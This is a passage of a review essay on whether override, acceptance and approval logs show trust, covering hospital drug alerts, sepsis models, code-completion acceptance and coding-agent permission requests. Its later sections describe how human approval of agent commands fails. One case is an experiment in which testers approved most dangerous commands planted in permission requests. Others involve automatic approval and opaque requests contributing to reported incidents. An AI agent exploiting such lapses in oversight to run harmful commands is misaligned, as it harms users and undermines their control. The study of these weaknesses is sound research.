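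Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the panel didn't know why. Technical staff found no fault in the rule. Interviews showed that the alert was interrupting bedside nurses, who thought this check was infection control's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to infection control staff instead of removing it, but give no figures for what happened afterwards.

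### Which alerts would clinicians remove?

*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) describes a more direct approach, which Van der Sijs and colleagues first published in 2008. Doctors at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam had complained about too many alerts, and the hospital's software could only turn an alert off for everyone at once.

In October 2005, clinicians there overrode 1,963 interaction alerts. The researchers picked 24 alerts that accounted for 72% of these overrides and showed them to 24 people, six each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy. They asked whether the hospital could turn each alert off for everyone without making patients less safe, and why.

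The answer was yes in 145 of 576 judgements (25%). For six of the alerts, the table shows how many of the six people in each group would remove them.

| Combination that triggers the alert | Overrides in the month | Internal medicine | Cardiology | Surgery | Pharmacy | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor (for blood pressure) and diuretic | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Selective beta blocker and insulin | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
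| Two drugs that can disturb heart rhythm | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor and potassium-saving diuretic | 112 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Potassium and potassium-saving diuretic | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Tacrolimus (for transplants) and a drug that slows its breakdown | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No alert had unanimous support for removal, and van der Sijs concluded that turning alerts off for the whole hospital wasn't feasible. Unanimity was impossible because six of the 24 people didn't want to remove any alert. But even removing every alert that at least half of the 24 rejected would have eliminated only three alerts and about 12% of the hospital's interaction overrides.

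The two potassium alerts show why people disagreed. Internists and cardiologists often wanted the alerts turned off because they routinely measure potassium in their patients. Surgeons said they didn't measure it regularly and preferred to keep the alerts, which may have been useful on their wards even if they were unnecessary on the others.

Clinicians overrode the heart rhythm alert 154 times in a month, but none of the 24 interviewed wanted to remove it, most often because they considered the danger serious. The people interviewed may not have been the ones who overrode it, but their answers are still hard to explain if overriding an alert usually means that clinicians have lost trust in it. Across all 24 alerts, more people tended to favour removing the ones that were overridden more often, but the correlation was only 0.44.

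### Overrides as a fault detector

Overrides can also help hospitals find alerts that need repair. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the free-text comments that clinicians at a Boston health system had left when overriding alerts. They examined 120 rules with at least ten comments each, checking a sample against patients' records. They judged 62 of the rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement. These 75 rules were 27% of all the rules in use, and the researchers hadn't checked rules with fewer than ten comments.

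They called a rule broken if it had contradicted its own stated logic even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. Other faults were large. One rule warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent measurement, but it also went off whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital fixed this, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Removing the rule because of its overrides would have eliminated the valid alerts along with the false ones.

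Irritated comments from clinicians were often a clue to a real error in a rule, and were more informative than how often clinicians commented. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of comments containing signs of irritation, such as angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. When they ranked them by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only eight of the top 20 did, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

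*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Boston and a second health system, in Nashville, made this routine. Each night, a program collects the day's override comments and emails them to a team that reviews them every working day. In one comment, a user complained that a patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the alert's list of beta blockers lacked a common one, carvedilol. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%.

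Many comments don't report faults. Rubins and colleagues classified 200 pieces of feedback, half from override comments and half from a separate feedback link. In 19%, the user said the alert had appeared inappropriately, and in 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 22% only explained why the patient was an exception. Sorting comments takes time, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise them.

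Override records can't show that an alert has stopped appearing, because clinicians can only override alerts they see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found this failure particularly difficult to detect. Some malfunctions occurred because staff accidentally disabled or edited rules. Clinicians who rely on the system may then assume that a dangerous prescription is safe because no alert appears.

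### What happens when hospitals prune alerts?

The heart rhythm alert that nobody in Rotterdam wanted to remove became a test of cutting back alerts. It warns about drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A very long interval can lead to a dangerous rhythm and sudden death. In 2007, after complaints about too many false alerts, the Dutch national drug database limited the warning to drugs with a well-established risk.

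Van der Sijs and colleagues applied the new rules to 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the old alert and who had ECGs from before and after. The new rules would have produced 23 alerts instead of 49, or 53% fewer. But 15 of the patients had developed a QT interval long enough to put them at risk, and the new rules would have missed eight of them. The share of alerts that concerned a patient at risk hardly changed, falling from 31% to 30%.

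The new rules removed 26 of the 49 alerts, including eight for patients at risk. Removing 26 at random would also have lost about eight, so the restriction made the alert less frequent but no more accurate. However, the 49 patients were a small and selected group, and the study measured ECG changes, not deaths or abnormal rhythms. Doctors had also overridden all 49 alerts, so the eight that were lost might not have changed anyone's treatment.

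Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, reviewed 11,350 of the most severe alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. They advised turning off four alerts and refining or downgrading 14 others, which they estimated would together eliminate about 32% of alerts. They describe these as irrelevant alerts in their summary, but as a share of all the alerts in the study in their results. They don't say how much of the reduction would come from turning off the four alerts.

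The four alerts warned against giving pregnant patients methotrexate, misoprostol, methylergonovine, or the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Naeem and colleagues explain that the hospital usually gives methotrexate injections for ectopic pregnancies and uses misoprostol for deliveries or abortions. It gives the other two after delivery. These are good reasons to ignore the alerts in a maternity ward. But methotrexate also treats arthritis and can severely harm a fetus, so a rheumatologist who doesn't know that a patient is pregnant needs the warning. Turning off the methotrexate alert only for obstetric uses would avoid this problem.

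The table compares these changes with the two repairs and with potassium alerts that account for each patient's risk. Muylle and colleagues tested those alerts in a 2020 study, which Naeem and colleagues cite.

| Change | Effect on the number of alerts | Evidence about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the digoxin rule (Aaron and colleagues) | 977 to 474 a week | None given |
| Adding carvedilol to a drug list (Rubins and colleagues) | Down 97% | None given |
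| Restricting QT alerts (van der Sijs) | 49 to 23, in a simulation | No alert for 8 of 15 patients at risk |
| Four removals and 14 other changes (Naeem and colleagues) | Down about 32%, as an estimate | None, because the hospital had not yet made the changes |
| Potassium alerts based on individual risk (Muylle and colleagues) | Down 92.8% | None given |

Only the QT study looked for patients whom a change might endanger, and it found some. Proving that removing an alert is safe would be difficult. AHRQ PSNet noted in 2019 that medication alerts had yet to improve clinical outcomes. If researchers can't detect the benefit of a whole alert system, they are unlikely to detect the harm from removing a few alerts.

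Removing unimportant alerts may make clinicians take the remaining ones more seriously. The Boston practices that Slight and colleagues studied had removed unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. That is much higher than the 9% accepted across the ten American sites described earlier, but the sites differed in many other ways.

### The sepsis model that Michigan paused

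In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused all alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They compared the weeks beginning 21 days before and 21 days after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

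Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share even if the model was working as well as before. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and call the alerts spurious. They explain that the model depended on a relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that changed in the pandemic, so the hospital's AI committee took the model out of use. Karandeep Singh, who headed that committee according to Michigan Medicine, co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent accounts. Neither paper reports whether staff took longer to recognise sepsis while the alerts were paused.

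The hospital acted quickly because nurses complained, but the complaints don't show whether the nurses had lost trust in the model or were just overwhelmed. In a crisis, a ward can get more alerts than its nurses can handle, even if every alert is accurate.

A hospital can also silence a model for individual patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and recommends silencing strategies because the updated model still gives many false alerts. But in the simulation described earlier, silencing the model after an early alert often hid a later, more useful one. Before adopting a silencing rule, hospitals should therefore test which true alerts it would suppress.

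### For everyone, or only for some?

The harm from removing an alert can depend on where it is removed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a potassium alert appears 1,000 times a year, 900 times on medical wards that measure potassium daily and 100 times on surgical wards that don't. Ten of the alerts reveal a danger that staff would otherwise miss, one on the medical wards and nine on the surgical wards. Staff could correctly override the other 99%. Removing the alert everywhere prevents 1,000 interruptions but loses all ten useful warnings, while removing it only on the medical wards prevents 900 interruptions and loses one useful warning.

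Turning off an alert for everyone is safest when it serves no purpose anywhere it appears. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that asked doctors to assign patients to a "primary team". One small community hospital didn't use such teams, so its health system turned the alert off there.

Turning off an alert only for certain specialties works well when their routines differ, such as in how often a ward measures potassium. It works less well for drug combinations prescribed by doctors in different specialties. Van der Sijs gives the example of a urologist who prescribes an alpha blocker to a patient already taking a beta blocker from an internist. Each doctor knows one of the drugs well but may not know how the two interact.

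Filtering alerts by patient deals with both problems if the record contains the right information. For one potassium interaction, Naeem and colleagues recommend an alert only if the patient's last potassium reading was above 5.5 or if the patient hasn't had a reading for seven days. Internists who measure potassium daily would rarely see this alert, while surgeons who don't would still get it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* applies the same idea to allergies, using records of drugs that a patient has tolerated. In 2009, van der Sijs thought QT alerts couldn't yet be filtered this way, because nobody knew how much age, heart disease and other factors each added to the risk.

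Letting each clinician choose which alerts to turn off would match individual trust most closely, but the people who most need an alert might remove it. In Rotterdam, the eight junior doctors made about ten requests each to turn alerts off, while the ten specialists made fewer than eight each. Some surgeons, however, wanted to keep every alert because they thought their specialty knew too little about interactions.

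The most common reason for wanting an alert removed was "I already know this", but a doctor who knows about an interaction can still make a mistake that an alert might prevent. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from doctors who had a sound plan but carried it out wrongly, often because they were busy or had been interrupted.

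## What do the acceptance and approval logs of coding assistants measure?

Programmers usually have more say than clinicians over which suggestions they see, and their software records far more of their responses. Early coding assistants mainly completed code as the programmer typed. Newer ones, called agents, edit files and run commands themselves, often after asking permission. Completion logs show which suggestions programmers accept, and agent logs also show which actions programmers approve and when they interrupt the agent. Google has used acceptance as a stand-in for trust, and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has interpreted growing use of automatic approval as a sign that trust is building.

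### How a suggestion becomes a log entry

A completion usually appears as grey text after the cursor. The programmer can press a key to accept it, or ignore it and keep typing. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) describe how this works in GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used assistants. When the software detects that a completion might help, such as when the cursor isn't in the middle of a word, it may request one from a language model. It drops the request if the programmer has already moved on. It logs each completion it shows and each one the programmer accepts. It also checks how much of the accepted code is still there after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes.

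The table shows averages for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022. Code counts as "mostly unchanged" if the programmer has altered less than a third of it.

| Event | Average per user | Per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for a completion | 13,085 | 100 |
| Completion shown | 1,872 | 14.3 |
| Completion accepted | 504 | 3.9 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 2.9 |
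| Completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 1.8 |

The acceptance rate is the third row divided by the second, or about 27%. A rejected completion lowers the rate by the same amount whether the programmer studied it and found a bug or never looked at it. An accepted completion counts in full even if the code didn't last, and about a quarter of them had been deleted or heavily rewritten within ten minutes.

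Ziegler and colleagues studied productivity rather than trust. They asked users how productive Copilot made them and compared the answers with the logs. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity of all the measures they tried, but it was only 0.24, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation. The share of accepted code that survived unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. The researchers suggest that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. If so, programmers may accept code that they don't expect to be right, which would make acceptance a poor sign of trust.

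A rising acceptance rate may not mean that trust is growing, because the rate can also rise when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 users each see the same number of suggestions, and half of them accept 40% while the other half accept 18%. The overall rate is 29%. If 30 people in the second group switch the assistant off, they drop out of the log and the overall rate rises to about 34%, although the remaining 70 users accept suggestions at the same rates as before.

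### Google's study of trust

*Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (2024) is the most direct attempt to study trust through acceptance. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues first interviewed 12 developers at Google about what made them trust AI tools. The developers mentioned the quality and length of suggestions, their knowledge of the programming language, their familiarity with the tool, and how critical or complex the task was.

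The researchers then looked for these factors in a million multi-line suggestions that Google's internal tool had shown to 59,000 developers. They estimated how each factor changed the odds of acceptance, holding the others constant and allowing for differences in how often developers accept suggestions. The last column of the table below converts some of their results into acceptance rates for a developer who would otherwise accept 25% of suggestions.

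| Factor | Odds multiplied by | A 25% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has Google's style qualification in the language | 1.305 | 30% |
| Model's own score for the suggestion is one standard deviation higher | 1.231 | 29% |
| Developer has not used the language in the past 90 days (compared with moderate use) | 0.909 | 23% |
| Suggestion appears in a test file | 0.792 | 21% |
| Suggestion is short or long instead of medium length | about 0.785 | 21% |

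The model's score estimates how likely a developer is to accept a suggestion. Brown and colleagues call it a measure of quality, and conclude that quality was the most important factor in acceptance. Their finding shows that the model predicts developers' decisions well, but not that developers recognise correct code. Even when the score was extremely high, developers accepted only half of the suggestions.

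The style qualification, which developers earn through a long review of how well their code follows Google's rules for a language, is harder to interpret. One interviewee had very little trust in C++ suggestions because they couldn't evaluate them, so qualified developers may accept more because they can check suggestions quickly. Brown and colleagues also point out that the model was trained on code that already followed the rules, so its style may appeal to people trained to look for it. In either case, two developers could expect the same share of suggestions to be correct and still accept different shares.

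Some of what developers said in interviews did not show up in the logs. Interviewees said they trusted AI less with critical work, but a task's official priority made no clear difference to acceptance. Priority may have been the wrong measure, since an urgent task isn't necessarily critical. Familiarity mattered much less than the interviews suggested. Having seen about 100 more suggestions raised the odds of acceptance by only 2%.

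Brown and colleagues argue that acceptance is a proxy for trust because developers who accept a suggestion make themselves vulnerable to code they didn't write. This fits Lee and See's definition, in which a trusting person stands to lose something. But a developer can accept a suggestion to read it properly and then delete it a second later, losing almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge this, and they didn't track what happened to accepted code. They also didn't ask the 59,000 developers how much they trusted the tool, so we can't tell how closely acceptance reflected their opinions.

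### Do programmers accept more where the code is better?

A programmer who works in several languages could accept many suggestions in one and few in another, much as a driver keeps cruise control on and switches off lane keeping. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) report acceptance rates by language at a business-data company with about 400 developers. Over 26 days in late 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but 20% of suggested lines. An accepted suggestion therefore added about 60% as many lines as the average suggestion contained, either because developers preferred short suggestions or because they took only part of a long one, which Zoominfo counts as a full acceptance.

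Acceptance ranged from about 14% to 32% across the 12 most common languages. TypeScript, Java, Python and JavaScript were all at about 30%, while HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL were lower, and Bakal and colleagues don't know why. The overall figure of 33% is higher than the rate for any of these languages, perhaps because it averages daily rates, which gives quiet weekend days with high acceptance as much weight as working days.

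Zoominfo's developers accepted nearly the same share of Copilot's suggestions in Java and JavaScript. Bakal and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Nadi that ran Copilot's answers to interview-style programming puzzles through automatic tests. About 60% of the Java answers were right, compared with about 30% of the JavaScript ones. If the developers had matched their acceptance to accuracy, we would expect them to have accepted a much larger share in Java. The similar rates are evidence that they didn't, but only weak evidence, because the puzzles are unlike a company's everyday code and Nguyen and Nadi tested an earlier version of Copilot.

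The evidence on tests, short programs that check whether other code works, is equally confusing. Engineers in Zoominfo's trial rated writing tests as one of Copilot's most useful abilities, but at Google, suggestions in test files were among the least likely to be accepted. Another study that Bakal and colleagues cite found that about 55% of the tests Copilot generated failed when it was adding to an existing set, and about 92% failed when there was no existing set. Google's developers may have been right to reject these suggestions, but they used a different tool. Brown and colleagues suggest that programmers may accept fewer suggestions in tests because they already know exactly what they want a test to do.

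Acceptance may depend more on the developer than on the suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues analysed about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's assistant showed to 113 developers. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the previous week, or if others on the same project had. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code made no significant difference.

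The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. Its 12 inputs describe the developer's habits, the project and the version of the editing software, but not the suggestion itself. It was right 92% of the time on a test set in which developers had accepted half the suggestions. With so few developers, a handful who accept almost everything or almost nothing could account for much of this accuracy. But if developers had mainly judged each suggestion on its merits, a program with no information about the suggestions should have done much worse.

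One of the company's results does suggest that developers notice quality. They accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editing software, which generally came with newer models. According to the company, the models' training data had fallen behind changes in its software, so their suggestions were less useful. If that is right, acceptance fell as the suggestions got worse. But nobody tested the suggestions, and later versions may also have had different users.

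None of these studies ran the suggested code to see whether it worked. To find out whether a programmer is more likely to accept correct suggestions, researchers would have to test every suggestion, including the rejected ones, and compare the same person's acceptance rates across languages or tasks.

### Raising the rate without improving the code

Companies can also change the acceptance rate by changing which suggestions they show. Suppose an assistant generates 1,000 suggestions and programmers would accept 300 of them. If a filter hides 400 suggestions, including 20 that programmers would have accepted, they will accept 280 of the remaining 600. The rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the model writes the same code. Programmers may well find the assistant more pleasant to use because it interrupts them less, but they accept slightly fewer suggestions in total.

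The company that Jiang and colleagues studied already used such a filter. Their new program was 92% accurate, which was 140% better than the filter. This implies that the filter was right only about 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Two companies with the same model could therefore report different acceptance rates because one has a better filter.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. A suggestion the programmer would have accepted whole then counts as two acceptances, but one the programmer rejects may count as only one rejection, because the second half may never be shown. They recommend the rate for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality.

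Tracking code until the programmer saves a finished version, called a commit, avoids some of these problems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the rest mostly from seven other agents. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users left out about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest.

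Users kept more of the agent's code when they relied on it more heavily. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when programmers and agents shared the writing. But a security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new flaws per line in the vibe-coded commits. The two groups may have been working on different kinds of project, and a scanner misses many flaws. Even so, programmers kept a larger share of the code in the sessions where it was less secure, which is hard to explain if the survival rate measures well-judged trust. Baumann and colleagues suggest that these users may have been checking less.

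### What experienced users let agents do

Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, it may ask the user to approve the action. Users can answer each request, create rules that allow certain commands, or let the agent do everything without asking. They can also interrupt the agent while it works, much as a driver briefly takes over from an automated driving system.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how these choices change with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

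Anthropic's explanation is that users stop checking every step and instead watch for problems. That seems plausible, and it would mean that automatic approval is not blind trust. New users can object when the agent asks permission, so they have less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions also liked Claude Code enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start.

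The default setting also makes the trend hard to interpret. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. A new user who wanted automatic approval would have counted as cautious until they found the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase may come from users switching to the setting they had always preferred.

Interruptions, like drivers' takeovers, don't directly measure distrust. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

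Interruptions also made up only about a tenth of users' objections in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

### Which tasks and actions get more scrutiny?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers on how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. About half gave them a lot of independence for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but fewer did so for security and compliance (39%) or planning (34%). We would expect this order if developers give agents more freedom where mistakes matter less or are easier to catch.

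However, the type of work accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in developers' answers. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6%, so some people generally give agents much more freedom than others do. The remaining 70.3% could include a lot of selective trust. For example, one developer might trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite, and their choices would cancel out in the averages for each type of work. But the 70.3% also includes random error in people's answers, which the survey can't separate from selective trust.

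Developers also say they treat an agent's requests differently depending on the action. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let it delete them. Some 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of their machine, and 76.6% said they read requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

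These choices depend on possible harm as well as trust. A developer might think an agent is equally likely to make a mistake when reading a file and when deleting one, but worry only about the deletion. In the same survey, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant permission if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its maker, but 82.2% were more willing if the agent was working in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage however unreliable the agent is.

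Developers may also overstate their caution. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A developer can therefore review an agent's code carefully but still approve its commands carelessly. This may reflect a difference in trust, but a changed line of code is also easier to inspect than the effects of a command. Developers who habitually compared the old and new versions of code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without a close look.

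### Does approving 97% of requests show trust?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. Users evidently don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. But they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, whereas a request to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with. Plans are also rarer and take longer to read, so people may give them more attention.

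An approval rate of 97% could be consistent with careful checking, because most requests are probably harmless. As with doctors who override nearly all alerts, we can't use the rate to distinguish careful people from careless ones, who would behave differently only when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by having a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

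The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users reject 3% of ordinary requests, so by that point the testers may have been rejecting dangerous commands hardly more often than harmless ones, although the two figures come from different people.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed a test could do no real harm. Anthropic also published the results to support a decision to replace most manual approvals with its automated check. Testers who reached 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared may have been the quickest to click from the start. Even if real users catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss many.

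### Trust or approval fatigue?

Researchers often attribute this behaviour to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. Like alert fatigue in hospitals, it can occur without any change in what people believe about the system. But the testers' results are also consistent with growing trust. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may decide not to read it.

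Survey and interview answers suggest that both familiarity and fatigue lead people to approve requests more readily. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some interviewees became more willing to grant permission as they gained experience with a particular agent. Others described only weariness. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and another said there were too many requests to go through.

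A survey by Wu and colleagues provides stronger evidence that people approve actions they worry about. In it, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about an agent leaking passwords or other secrets, and 62% about it running unsafe commands. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. If approval mainly reflected a belief that agents are safe, we would expect developers who knew of a problem to be less likely to approve actions without a close look.

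Some users turn the requests off for the same reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems. Automatic approval, which lets an agent act without asking, contributed to 80 of them. The paper explains that these users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session, so people use the setting for reasons other than confidence in the agent. The paper can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because it examines only cases where something went wrong.

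In 31 of the 290 reports, including some that also involved automatic approval, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, an agent might ask to run a short, familiar-looking command that starts a script without showing what the script does. Reading such a request more carefully wouldn't help much. In the decision model, a user who can't tell good requests from bad ones should either approve them all or reject them all, and rejecting them all would make the agent useless.

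Approval rates also leave out actions that users are no longer asked to approve, so the 97% covers only the requests that people still answer. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Users who permanently allow the commands they trust will see fewer routine requests, which should lower their approval rate, while those who tire of the requests and bypass them all drop out of the figures.

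As with hospital alerts, researchers could separate fatigue from trust by varying how quickly requests arrive and asking people how likely they think a harmful one is. They could give two groups the same 50 harmless requests, one group within an hour and the other over several days, and then show everyone a dangerous command. If the first group missed the command more often but both groups gave similar estimates, fatigue would be the better explanation.

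In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Researchers will therefore have fewer manual approvals to study, and a user who approves nothing by hand may simply have kept the default.

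## Should AI products let users switch capabilities on and off separately?

Coding agents that ask about every command soon cause approval fatigue. Developers could instead ask users once about each kind of thing their product does. Under this proposal, a product would have:

- named capabilities, described by what they do for the user, such as "search the web" or "send email"
- a switch for each capability, which turns off that capability and nothing else
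- reliability information beside each switch, giving how often the capability gets things right, on which tasks and in which version of the software
- a record of known failures, including any that this user has reported, and whether the developer has fixed them.

Choosing a model differs from switching off a capability because it replaces the software behind every capability at once, so the user may get better arithmetic but worse prose. Approving an action settles only one case, while a switch applies to every case until the user changes it. The same person might use all three controls, picking a model, switching off its access to email and approving each calendar booking.

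### Losing one function or the whole product

Suppose an assistant's search, summaries and translations save someone 8, 5 and 2 minutes a day, but its automatic email rewriting wastes 20. If the assistant has only one switch, the user should turn it off, because leaving it on wastes 5 minutes a day overall. With separate switches, the user can turn off just the rewriting and save 15 minutes a day. If the rewriting wasted only 10 minutes, a user with one switch should leave the assistant on, but would save 5 minutes a day instead of 15.

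Drivers would face the same problem if their cars had one switch for all driving aids. FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), a summary of the MdynamiX survey, reports that many drivers found speed assist and lane keeping less reliable than adaptive cruise control and used them less. With a single switch, drivers who wanted either of those functions off would have to give up cruise control too. Some drivers already face a smaller version of this choice because their cars don't let them switch off ordinary lane keeping without losing emergency lane keeping.

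Separate switches might also help people judge each capability by its own record, but the evidence for this is weaker. Information about each drone's performance made students' ratings more accurate in Shaw's experiment, but separate names and voices didn't help students in the smart-home experiment. Giving each capability a name and a switch may therefore do little to help people judge it unless they also know how reliable it is. None of these experiments compared separate switches with a single one.

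Developers could learn how often a capability fails much faster than any one user could. If 1,000 people each use a capability 20 times and it fails 14% of the time, a developer who can detect the failures, about 2,800 in total, will know the failure rate almost exactly.

Detecting them is the hard part, and no one does it systematically, even for cars. In *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies*, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026) call the lack of EU-wide monitoring and open data on how driving aids perform a critical gap.

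Developers would also find out which capability a user rejected, which they can't learn from a cancelled subscription. They still wouldn't know whether the user found it inaccurate, irritating or unnecessary. They could ask, but hospitals that asked clinicians why they overrode alerts often got useless answers. Developers also can't study new failures in a capability that stays off.

### What browsers and chatbots offer

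Mozilla built part of this proposal into version 148 of its Firefox browser in February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that users can manage separately: translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a sidebar chatbot. A single switch blocks all of Firefox's generative AI features, including future ones. Users' choices stay in place when the browser updates.

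Firefox therefore has the names and the switches, but Mozilla's announcement doesn't mention reliability figures or a record of failures. The switch that blocks everything also stops pop-ups and reminders about AI features. That suits the many people who, according to Mozilla, want nothing to do with AI. But someone who blocks everything because of poor link previews won't get a reminder when Mozilla improves them.

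The chatbot switch covers far more than the other four. Users can choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another chatbot for the sidebar, and each can do hundreds of things. Someone who trusts a chatbot to explain a word but not to add up a column of figures can only keep the sidebar or remove it.

Chrome users have had less control over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. According to PPC Land's *Firefox hands you the AI kill switch you've been asking for*, outside developers wrote extensions because Chrome's own options were insufficient. The extensions show that some people want a switch for AI Overviews, but not how many.

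ChatGPT and Claude have let users separately control web search, memory of earlier conversations, and access to outside apps such as email. These switches are even harder to interpret as signs of trust than those in a car, because privacy is an obvious reason to use them. A person may switch off memory that works correctly because the chatbot mentioned something they didn't want brought up again.

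Neither Mozilla nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people use each switch, or how many turn a capability back on. OpenAI publishes regularly updated data on how people use ChatGPT, from a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. The data cover topics, locations, use at work, and whether people are asking questions or requesting a task. They can't show whether a person who never asks about recent news has switched off search or just isn't interested.

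### Do people change the settings?

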